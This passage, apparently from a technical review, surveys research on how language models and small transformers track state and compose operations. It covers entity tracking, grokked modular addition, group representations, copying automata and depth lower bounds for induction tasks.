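The models discussed so far were all trained on the task itself. Recent studies of pretrained language models without this training have not found the same associative mechanisms.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They gave models descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the final token correctly identified which objects were in that box about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Probes for the locations of all the objects were right less than 30% of the time. Earlier states of the box were not readable in earlier layers either, although they would be if the model applied the instructions one after another. Tang and colleagues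 conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question.

They found that removal works through a tag on the object, which lowers the object's probability whichever box the instruction names. So if the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, the model should wrongly omit the hat from Box 3's contents. CodeLlama-13B did so in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag at a single layer corrected about 60 to 65% of these errors, which is good evidence that the tag causes them.

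The task may partly explain the difference from Li and colleagues' results. Each instruction names an object and overwrites its location, so a model can place an object by finding the latest instruction about it. This is the flip-flop monoid from earlier. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues more generally that transformers often succeed at state tracking by turning it into retrieval from the context.

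Swaps are harder to handle this way, because the effect of a swap depends on where the objects already are. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemma-4-26B had to give an object's location after a series of swaps, without writing out any reasoning. It was right every time after one swap, 88 to 94% of the time after two, and only 40 to 75% of the time after three or four. It could still give the text of the last swap every time, so the difficulty was in combining the swaps rather than finding them.

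*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found a similar divide. Two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters got about 90% of overwriting problems right but did no better than chance on swap problems, at every length tested. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, also did well on overwriting but fell to chance on swaps and increments when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These tests measured only the answers, so they do not show how the frontier models solve the shorter problems.

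In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) examined the internal computations of models on a related task. The models had to give the value of the last variable in a chain of assignments such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B". Thirteen pretrained models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. In Qwen3-8B, the final position resolved the references in sequence, starting with the nearest and working backward, and a late layer then copied the value.

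Jin and colleagues then trained about 65,000 parameters added to one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy on chains of 24 lines rose from 15.5% to 99%. The model now passed information about each line's chain to later lines, and the number of lines that a probe could assign to the right chain grew from 5 to 16 over seven layers. This resembles the associative algorithm in that the model processes many positions at once, but the number of lines did not double with each layer. The frozen layers performed nearly all the computation, so a pretrained model may have mechanisms for composition that it doesn't use by default.

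One reason may be that ordinary text rarely gives the full state after every step, as Li and colleagues' training data did. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues rewrote permutation tracking as code that occasionally prints its variables. Transformers trained to predict the next token of this code still failed, although some recurrent networks succeeded.

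Pretrained models often do much better when they can write out their reasoning, but part of the computation then happens in the written steps. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked models to move files whose locks changed during the task. The prompt showed when a lock had been toggled but not whether it was now open or closed, so the model had to combine the toggles, as in the light-switch example. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action. When asked directly about a lock, without reasoning, it tended to give the value from before the toggle, as it would if it retrieved the last stated value.

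Mouseli and Moayedi also inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value, and the models acted on the inserted reasoning even though the true history remained in the prompt. An investigator testing for composition inside the layers should therefore make the model answer immediately, because otherwise it can write down each intermediate state and read the latest one from its own text.

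## Reading a learned operation from the weights

A model must be able to compute a single product to compose a long sequence. When each token always stands for the same element, a network can learn the whole operation table during training. Researchers have worked out from the weights how small networks do this. Tests of single sums leave open whether a model that always answers correctly has memorised the table or found a method, and these results bear on that question.

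### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113. Each input was two numbers and an equals sign. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

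The trained model treats addition as rotation. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number, and its embedding stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Write $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$ for the angles of the two inputs. The attention and MLP layers then use the identity

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, the output matrices give each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ mod 113.

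For addition mod 5 with $k=1$, each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before. The number 2 is at 144° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the angle for 1. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81.

With 113 numbers, one circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The model therefore uses five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores high on one circle tends to score low on another. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

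Multiplying the cosines takes a nonlinear step. Suppose that a neuron can square its input. Then four neurons are enough to get the cosine of the sum:

$$(\cos u + \cos v)^2 - (\cos u - \cos v)^2 - (\sin u + \sin v)^2 + (\sin u - \sin v)^2 = 4\cos(u+v).$$

The trained model's neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so they can only approximate this. Even so, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in each neuron's activation for 433 of the 512 neurons.

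Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. The model therefore depends on these frequencies and seems to use little else.

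The same method can distinguish memorising from computing. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss on the training pairs stayed flat, but the loss calculated without the five frequencies rose. The model was replacing its memorised answers with rotation before its accuracy on unseen pairs improved.

Other networks may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm for all of them, but according to the earlier work it reviews, changing the training settings can change the circuit. For modular addition, one-layer MLP networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

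### From angles to matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended this explanation to all finite groups. They used representations, which map each group element $a$ to an invertible matrix $\rho(a)$ such that $\rho(ab) = \rho(a)\rho(b)$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. An irreducible representation does not break down into smaller ones.

Their proposed algorithm, Group Composition via Representations (GCR), has three steps:

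1. The embeddings turn $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The MLP multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. The output matrix gives each candidate $c$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The right answer, $c = ab$, gets the highest score because it makes $abc^{-1}$ the identity. One can choose orthogonal matrices to represent a finite group, so no diagonal entry exceeds 1, and the trace reaches its maximum only at the identity matrix. For a rotation through the angle $w_k(a+b-c)$, the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is twice the cosine term in Nanda and colleagues' account.

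$S_3$ has a two-dimensional representation as the symmetries of a triangle. The identity has trace 2, each swap has trace 0, and the other two elements have trace −1. In the notation used earlier, 213 times 132 is 312, so the candidate 312 scores 2, the three swaps score 0, and the other two candidates score −1.

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on $S_5$. Two representations accounted for almost everything it learned: the sign representation, which gives 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

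The MLP results show why variance is a poor measure of importance. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, $\rho(ab)$ explained only 11.3% of the variance, while $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ together explained about 77%. Yet removing $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, and removing the other two made no difference.

The networks did not always learn the same representations. Across 50 runs on $S_5$, most learned two, usually sign and standard, but some learned different ones or more than two. Identifying the representations in one network therefore does not show which ones another network uses, even if both follow GCR.

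### The dispute over cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on $S_5$ and $S_6$, but found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. In their account, the network uses cosets, the sets formed by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and each of its cosets contains all the permutations that send object 1 to the same place.

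Applying $a$ and then $b$ sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when $a$ sends object 1 to the place that $b$ moves to place 5. A neuron can check this with addition alone. Let $a$ contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on where it sends object 1, and let $b$ contribute the negative of the number assigned to the place it moves to place 5. The total is zero if the two places match and nonzero otherwise.

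ReLU discards negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the two neurons indicate when the product does not send object 1 to place 5. The 25 combinations of an object and a place are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

The evidence for this account looked strong. Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varied within the cosets of a subgroup, relative to its overall variance. Across 228 trained networks, this ratio was below one millionth for the vast majority of neurons. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that positive and negative totals counted equally. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, as expected if the network only has to distinguish zero totals from nonzero ones.

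The logits cannot settle the matter, because the two accounts can predict the same ones. To get the standard representation, one takes the $5 \times 5$ permutation matrices and removes the direction in which all five coordinates are equal. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of objects that stay in place, and removing this direction subtracts 1. Hence

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}) = (\text{number of objects that } ab \text{ and } c \text{ send to the same place}) - 1.$$

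Apart from the constant, which doesn't affect the probabilities, the right-hand side is what a network would get by counting the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both groups described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons combine. For the standard representation, they found five evenly spaced vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_5$ in four dimensions, which the matrices permute. The network has a neuron for every pair of these vectors. Let $g = a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $c = ab$. The neurons together add

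$$-\sum_{i,j} \bigl(v_i \cdot \rho(g)v_j\bigr)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot v_i - u \cdot v_j)$$

to the logit of $c$, where $u$ is a fixed vector.

We can check that this gives the right answer. If the vectors have length 1, then $v_i \cdot v_j$ is 1 when $i = j$ and −1/4 otherwise. Since $\rho(g)$ sends $v_j$ to some $v_{g(j)}$, the sum equals

$$\frac{S}{4} - \frac{5}{4}\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot v_{g(j)} - u \cdot v_j),$$

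where $S$ is the same for every $c$. If $c = ab$, nothing moves and the second term is zero. For any other $c$, at least one vector moves to another with a larger value of $u \cdot v$, provided that these five values are all different. The second term then lowers the logit.

This circuit explains both earlier observations. Each neuron uses one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Each neuron is also constant on cosets, because its input from $a$ can take only five values.

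Wu and colleagues tested the three accounts by trying to use each one to prove a network's accuracy faster than by checking every input. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them but gave no guarantee for roughly half. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network, and they could not get a useful bound from the representation account. A failed proof does not refute an explanation, since the bound may be too pessimistic. But many of the networks for which the proof failed did differ from the proposed circuit. For example, some of the pairs had no neuron.

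They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got similar results. The interventions therefore support the coset account less strongly than they first appeared to.

More recent theory supports part of the representation account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, in an idealised form of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation and its conjugate. Its weights also reduce to the form $x^{\top}\rho(a)y$ for fixed vectors $x$ and $y$, as in Wu and colleagues' neurons. For commutative groups, a neuron almost always settles on the representation that was strongest in it at the start of training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls this a "lottery ticket" mechanism.

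The theorem covers every finite group, but only for networks that square their inputs and train on the full table. It also doesn't require the vectors to form a small set that the group permutes, which is the property that produces the cosets. So it seems well established that networks use irreducible representations, but the best account of how ReLU networks combine them fits only about half of the $S_5$ networks tested.

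### Multiplication without inverses

GCR scores a candidate $c$ using its inverse, so it cannot work as stated when some elements have no inverse. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* by training a one-layer transformer on multiplication mod 165. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, any multiple of 3, 5 or 11 lacks an inverse.

They propose that the model sorts the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus and then applies GCR within each class. Mod 15, the classes are:

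- **Divisor 1:** 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14
- **Divisor 3:** 3, 6, 9, 12
- **Divisor 5:** 5, 10
- **Divisor 15:** 0

Each class is a group with its own identity. In the class {3, 6, 9, 12}, the local identity is 6, because multiplying any member by 6 leaves it unchanged mod 15. For example, 6 × 12 is 72, which is 12 mod 15. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 is 36, which is 6 mod 15.

To compute 4 × 3, the model would first determine that the answer belongs to this class. It would then multiply the product, 12, by the local inverse $c^{\sharp}$ of each candidate $c$ and check how close the result is to the local identity. The successive powers of 3 are 3, 9, 12 and 6, so we can place them at 90°, 180°, 270° and 0°. Each candidate's score is twice the cosine of the result's angle.

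| Candidate $c$ | Local inverse $c^{\sharp}$ | $12 \times c^{\sharp}$ mod 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 9 | −2 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

There are eight classes mod 165. Chen and colleagues looked for a few dominant frequencies in the embeddings of every class except the two smallest, then used traces at those frequencies to predict the logits. The next table gives the results for every class except the one that contains only 0.

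| Common divisor | Numbers in class | Main frequencies | Embedding variance explained | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 33 | 4 | – | – | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | – | – | 99.4% |

The embedding result is strongest for the largest class, where a tenth of the frequencies explain 97% of the variance. It is weaker for the class of eight, where the model uses more than half of the frequencies. The order is roughly reversed for the logits. In the largest class, the traces leave more than a quarter of the logit variance unexplained, so the model may also be doing something else.

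One attention head seemed to respond to the classes, while the other three followed finer differences within them. This may be how the model finds the class of the answer, but attention is not essential for that. A version without attention, which received both numbers side by side, learned faster and performed equally well.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. They did not remove or replace any part of the model, and they have not worked out how its neurons combine the two numbers. One could test the account by swapping the MLP's output between 4 × 3 and 14 × 3, which both equal 12 mod 15. If that output represents the product by its class and its place within the class, the swap should not change the answer.

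The results also cover only one-layer models and square-free moduli, which are those not divisible by any square greater than 1. The method fails mod 4, for example, because 2 is alone in its class and 2 × 2 is 0, which is in another class, so the class has no local identity. Chen and colleagues suggest that joining tokens into a sequence resembles this kind of non-invertible operation, but they did not test this.

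### How these circuits differ from copying

The weights of a model that computes products should look different from those of a model that copies answers.

| Part of the model | Copying by induction | Computing $a \cdot b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Only need to let equal tokens match | Arrange the elements by their algebra, for example on circles |
| Attention | Goes to the token after an earlier match | Goes to the two operands |
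| MLP | Not needed for the match or the copy | Combines the operands into the product |
| Output | Raises the attended token | Scores every candidate, including ones not in the prompt |

To see why the MLP matters, take the light switch from earlier, where the operation is addition mod 2. Let $D(a,b)$ be the logit of 1 minus the logit of 0. If the attention pattern is fixed and there is no MLP, each operand contributes separately, so $D(a,b) = F(a) + G(b)$ for some functions $F$ and $G$. It follows that

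$$D(0,1) + D(1,0) = D(0,0) + D(1,1).$$

But correct answers require both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative. Attention that varies with the operands can supply some of the missing nonlinearity, as it does in two heads of Nanda and colleagues' model. A search for composition should therefore cover the heads as well as the MLP.

*Assign and Add* (2026) found this division of labour in a small model trained on modular addition. Probes showed that the second-layer MLP was critical for computing the sum. The inputs to its neurons closely matched the form $\cos(w_k a + \alpha) + \cos(w_k b + \beta)$, as the rotation account predicts.

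Structured embeddings alone are weaker evidence of a learned operation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic number embeddings appear in all the language models examined, but that a linear classifier can separate the numbers only under some training conditions. A model may therefore have periodic embeddings and still copy its answer on a particular prompt.

### Addition in production models

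Larger language models must add numbers of any size, and they learn to do so from ordinary text. In 2025, Anthropic traced how interpretable features connect into circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the detailed results, and a review of it by ht0324 describes the model's addition as a set of learned heuristics and "lookup table" features. One such feature responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

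This feature acts as one entry in a table for addition mod 10. This counts as composition by the definition used here, because the answer depends on the operands and does not have to appear earlier in the prompt. The feature does not determine the tens digit, so other parts of the model must supply it.

Studies of other models have found both rotation and separate handling of size and digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. They propose that the models add using a method they call the "Clock", which resembles Nanda and colleagues' rotations. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews an earlier study of a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, in which the MLP layers used low-frequency waves to estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers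 used high-frequency waves for modular arithmetic.

Llama models apply the same mechanism to other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes on sums of numbers up to 199 and found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, starting at around layer 15. Similar patterns appeared in tasks involving hours, months or weekdays. In an example from the company Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, although using a circle of 12 months would seem more natural.

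Lookup features and rotations are compatible, since a feature for numbers ending in 6 can read that digit from a wave of period 10. The evidence does not show how much each contributes, and newer models may add differently. Their errors could help identify which method they use. According to *Close enough?*, one account of how models add numbers of about ten digits predicts that noise will sometimes push an internal carry signal over a boundary, making a digit of the answer off by one. A model that copied an answer from the wrong place would tend to reproduce a number from earlier in the prompt.

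## How copying and composition are formally related

Copying is a form of composition, even though copying and computing leave different traces in a model's weights. Each token acts on a record of the text so far, and reading a text composes these actions. Copying differs from tracking parity or permutations in the monoid that the actions form. The monoid for copying is aperiodic, so it contains no nontrivial group, while the monoids for parity and permutations do. This difference affects how many layers a transformer needs.

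### Copying as a finite automaton

To apply the simplest copying rule, which matches only the current token, one need only remember that token and, for each token in the vocabulary, the token that last followed it. When token $b$ arrives after token $a$, we write $b$ into the entry for $a$ and make $b$ the current token. The prediction is the entry for $b$, or $\bot$ if that entry is still empty. With a vocabulary of just 0 and 1, the text 0 1 1 0 gives these states:

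| Text so far | Current token | Last successor of 0 | Last successor of 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $\bot$ | $\bot$ | $\bot$ |
| 0 1 | 1 | 1 | $\bot$ | $\bot$ |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This is an automaton with finitely many states. With $V$ tokens, the current token has $V+1$ possible values (including "none yet"), and so does each of the $V$ entries. The automaton therefore has at most $(V+1)^{V+1}$ states, or 27 when $V=2$. Only 11 of the 27 can occur. For example, if a text contains a 1 and ends in 0, the last successor of 1 must be 0.

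Each token is a function from states to states, and each string is the composite of its tokens' functions. These functions form a finite monoid. It isn't commutative, since 0 1 and 1 0 lead to different states.

To show that this monoid is aperiodic, take any non-empty string $w$ and read it twice, from any state. Every token in $w$ now has a successor, because the second copy follows the first. The last $|w|$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, where $|w|$ is the length of $w$, fix the entries for all these tokens. Those pairs are the same after a third reading. An entry for a token outside $w$ can change only once, when the first token of $w$ follows the old current token. The third reading therefore changes nothing:

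$$w^3 = w^2.$$

One reading is not always enough, because a single 0 leaves the entry for 0 empty and only a second 0 fills it. The same argument works for a rule that matches $k$ tokens, except that the state settles after $k+1$ readings.

Every group inside the copying monoid is trivial, because a nontrivial group would prevent the state from settling. If $g$ belongs to a group inside the monoid and $g^{n+1} = g^n$, then multiplying both sides by the inverse of $g^n$ shows that $g$ is the group's identity. By contrast, flipping a light switch always changes its state, and repeatedly applying the permutation 231 in $S_3$ cycles through three states.

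One can test whether a model is copying or composing by taking a prompt that ends in two copies of some block and adding a third. The extra copy doesn't change the copying rule's later predictions, whatever text follows, but it changes the running product in a group unless the block's product is the identity. A model whose predictions stay the same could still be doing some other aperiodic task, such as tracking a variable that a program overwrites.

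With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the automaton would need about 780,000 bits to store one state, which is a table with an entry for each token. A transformer keeps its context, so an induction head can look up the one entry it needs in the text instead of storing the whole table.

### Which automata a retrieving transformer can run

Other aperiodic automata also reduce to retrieval. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) uses a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes that breaks any automaton into a chain of simpler ones, each of which takes the states of those before it as part of its input. If the original automaton is aperiodic, every automaton in the chain can be an identity–reset automaton. Each input to such an automaton either leaves its state unchanged or resets it to a state that depends only on that input. A head can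 therefore find the current state by attending to the most recent input that caused a reset.

Applying this decomposition to the copying automaton gives the induction circuit. The first link stores the current token, so every input resets it. The remaining links are the table entries. The entry for A resets to the new token when the previous token is A, and otherwise doesn't change. Finding the first link's state before each input requires a head that attends to the previous position. Reading the table requires a head that attends to the most recent position whose preceding token matches the current one.

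Yang and colleagues also write out a program with the same two steps for a similar task, in which letters and digits alternate. The program replaces each digit with the one that followed the previous occurrence of the same letter, or with "?" if the letter has not appeared before, so a3b2b1a2 becomes a?b?b2a3.

Their main theorem concerns languages in the formal sense of sets of strings. It makes four assumptions:

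- Each head attends only to its highest-scoring position, and ties go to the leftmost or rightmost candidate.
- A mask limits each head to positions on one side, and no position can attend to itself.
- The model has no other information about position.
- One fixed network accepts or rejects strings of every length, using its output at the last position.

Under these assumptions, the transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the languages one can build from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because they are the strings of a's and b's that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row. The strings made only of an even number of a's do not form a star-free language. Schützenberger proved in 1965 that the star-free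 languages are exactly those that aperiodic automata recognise. These transformers can therefore copy, but they cannot compute parity or track permutations for strings of every length.

The assumptions about masking and position matter. In standard transformers, a position can attend to itself. If we allow only this kind of mask and keep the other assumptions, the model can no longer distinguish a single token from several identical ones in a row. It therefore can't implement the copying rule, which predicts nothing after a single 0 but predicts 0 after 0 0. Adding position vectors made of sines and cosines with rational frequencies lets the model recognise strings of even length, although that task involves a group of two elements. The model still can't compute parity, because the vectors encode only position, which doesn't help it count how many tokens are 1.

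Yang and colleagues also prove that adding layers always lets these models recognise more languages. Their results do not apply to softmax attention. They defend hard attention partly by citing evidence that real transformers struggle to learn parity, but Li and colleagues' models did learn it for sequences up to about as long as those in training. Hard attention is therefore a better model of copying heads than of heads that count.

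### Counting all the matches

When an induction head averages over all its one-token matches, the result depends only on the last token and the bigram counts, which are the number of times each token follows another. To merge the counts for two pieces of text, we also need each piece's first and last tokens, because joining the pieces creates one new pair.

Let $f$ be the first token of a non-empty string, $\ell$ its last token, and $N$ the table of its bigram counts. Joining two strings combines their summaries as follows:

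$$(f, \ell, N)\cdot(f', \ell', N') = (f,\ \ell',\ N + N' + E_{\ell f'}),$$

where $E_{\ell f'}$ has a 1 in the entry for $\ell$ followed by $f'$ and zeros elsewhere. A single token $a$ has the summary $(a, a, 0)$, and we add an identity for the empty string. The product is associative, because with three strings either bracketing gives

$$N + N' + N'' + E_{\ell f'} + E_{\ell' f''}.$$

Splitting the sequence 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 after the third token gives 0 1 1 and 0 0 0 1. The left part contains the adjacent pairs 0 1 and 1 1 once each. The right part contains 0 0 twice and 0 1 once. Joining the parts adds one pair, 1 0. The current token, 1, has been followed once by 0 and once by 1, so the averaging rule gives each a probability of one half.

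This summary and the copying automaton discard different information. The strings 0 0 1 0 and 0 1 0 0 have the same first token, last token and bigram counts, so the averaging rule makes the same prediction after each. But the most recent successor of 0 is 1 in the first string and 0 in the second, so a rule that uses only the latest match makes different predictions.

The summaries form an infinite monoid, since the counts can grow without limit. The monoid contains no nontrivial group, because joining strings adds their lengths and no later step can reduce them. Counts are still more useful than a record of the latest match, because a later layer can take a count mod 2 to get its parity, which no aperiodic automaton can track. A mechanism that averages over matches therefore has one of the ingredients of group computation, although ordinary induction uses only the ratios between counts.

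### Softmax attention ignores order

Suppose that a head has computed its query, and let $s_j$ be the score of position $j$ and $v_j$ its value. Pooling the values is then a fold, which means combining a list of items with an associative operation. Hsu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ELSA*, summarise any block of positions by three quantities: the highest score $m$, the total weight $S = \sum_j e^{s_j - m}$, and the weighted sum of values $W = \sum_j e^{s_j - m} v_j$. Two blocks $a$ and $b$ merge into

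$$m = \max(m_a, m_b), \qquad S = e^{m_a - m} S_a + e^{m_b - m} S_b,$$

$$W = e^{m_a - m} W_a + e^{m_b - m} W_b.$$

The identity is $(-\infty, 0, 0)$, and the head's output is $W/S$. Subtracting the highest score only prevents the exponentials from overflowing. Without this subtraction, merging two blocks adds their totals, so the operation is associative and commutative.

If one block has scores of 2 and 0, then $m = 2$ and $S = 1.135$. A second block with a single score of 0 has $m = 0$ and $S = 1$. Merging them gives $S = 1.135 + 0.135 = 1.271$ to three decimals, so the first position gets a weight of $1/1.271$, or 0.79, the same as when we applied the softmax to all three scores at once earlier.

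Hsu and colleagues use the merge to compute exact attention in parallel. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length, but they all take place inside one attention layer, so they do not let a model compose more operations.

Because the fold is commutative, a head's output cannot depend on token order unless the positions themselves carry information about it. The copying rule requires B after A B C A and C after A C B A. At the final A, a first-layer head without position information computes the same collection of scores and values for both texts, so it produces the same output. Order can enter through position information, the mask, or what earlier layers have written at each position.

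In the induction circuit, a previous-token head in an earlier layer labels each position with the token before it, so every position carries a complete pair. Counting pairs is then an ordinary sum, with no extra term for the join. A commutative fold can therefore do the counting, even though the original problem depends on token order.

### Why one small layer is not enough

The same ability to merge summaries limits what one layer can do. Sanford and colleagues prove that if a one-layer transformer solves the copying task for every input of length $n$ over three symbols, then

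$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is now the embedding dimension and $p$ is the number of bits of precision. The symbol $\Omega(n)$ means at least some constant times $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, $f_1, \ldots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i$ and wants to know $f_i$. Alice can send Bob one message, but she doesn't know $i$. Her message must have at least $k$ bits, because if two different lists produced the same message, Bob would get some bit wrong for one of them.

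They build the input

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \cdots e_k\, f_k\ ?$$

in which Bob sets $e_i$ to "?" and every other $e$ to 0. If Alice's bits are 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second, the input is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The copying rule finds the earlier "?" and outputs the 0 after it, which is the bit Bob wants.

In one layer, the score and value at a position depend only on that position, its token and the query. Alice can therefore combine all her positions into one summary per head without knowing $i$. She sends these summaries to Bob, who merges them with his own to get the transformer's answer. Her message takes a constant times $hmp$ bits. Since it must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

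The argument fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the vector at Alice's position can include the symbol Bob placed before it, so she can no longer compute the second layer's summary alone. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads and dimensions and about $\log n$ bits of precision. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers are also enough to match any fixed number of tokens, whereas an earlier construction with one head per layer needed three layers.

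The theorem allows arbitrary functions for the queries, keys, values and output, so it does not depend on a weak MLP or a poor choice of position vectors. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments show that small one-layer transformers cannot check nested brackets.

But the bound rules out little for models of ordinary size. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 147{,}456$, far more than the number of tokens in many texts. The theorem doesn't prevent such a layer from solving the three-symbol task on a text of 1,000 tokens. So architecture and training, as well as this limit, must help explain why real one-layer models failed to form induction heads.

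### Copying several times in a row

Some tasks require the model to copy from a place that it can find only by copying first. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study a $k$-hop version of the induction task. In the text

$$\texttt{b a e b c a b e b d e a}$$

the final a points to the b after the previous a. That b points in turn to the c after the b before it. The one-hop answer is b, and the two-hop answer is c.

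Doing the hops one after another would take at least one layer for each. Sanford and colleagues prove that

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers are enough, with one head per layer and a constant embedding dimension. The first two layers give every position a pointer to its one-hop target. If each position then reads the pointer stored at its target, it gets a two-hop pointer. Another round gives four hops, then eight. Following pointers is a composition of functions, which is associative, so the model can combine hops in the same way as the associative algorithm combines permutations.

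This construction also assumes that the model can apply any function to the vector at each position, with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The evidence that logarithmic depth is necessary is weaker because it relies on a conjecture, which Sanford and colleagues treated as unproved in 2024. According to the conjecture, many computers that communicate in rounds need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one large cycle in a network from two cycles of half the size.

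Their experiments fit the formula well. They trained transformers with two to six layers on 100-token texts made from four symbols. Four layers handled up to four hops, five handled up to eight, and six handled up to 16, the most they tested. The attention patterns also closely matched the pointers in the construction.

Parallel attention gives transformers a large advantage here. For a text of $N$ tokens, a recurrent network needs either $k$ layers or a width of at least a constant times $N/k^6$. Similarly, a one-layer transformer that writes out its reasoning must either write at least $k$ intermediate tokens or have a product of head count, dimension and precision that is at least a constant times $N/k^6$.

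A task can use copying at every step and still need composition across layers. Finding an induction head in a model performing such a task explains one step, but not how the model combines several.

### Tracking groups with a few layers

Attention heads that count can also track some groups. For parity, a head can assign 1 to each flip and 0 to every other token, then take the average. Multiplying the average by the sequence length gives the number of flips, which an MLP can reduce mod 2. This takes one layer for any sequence length.

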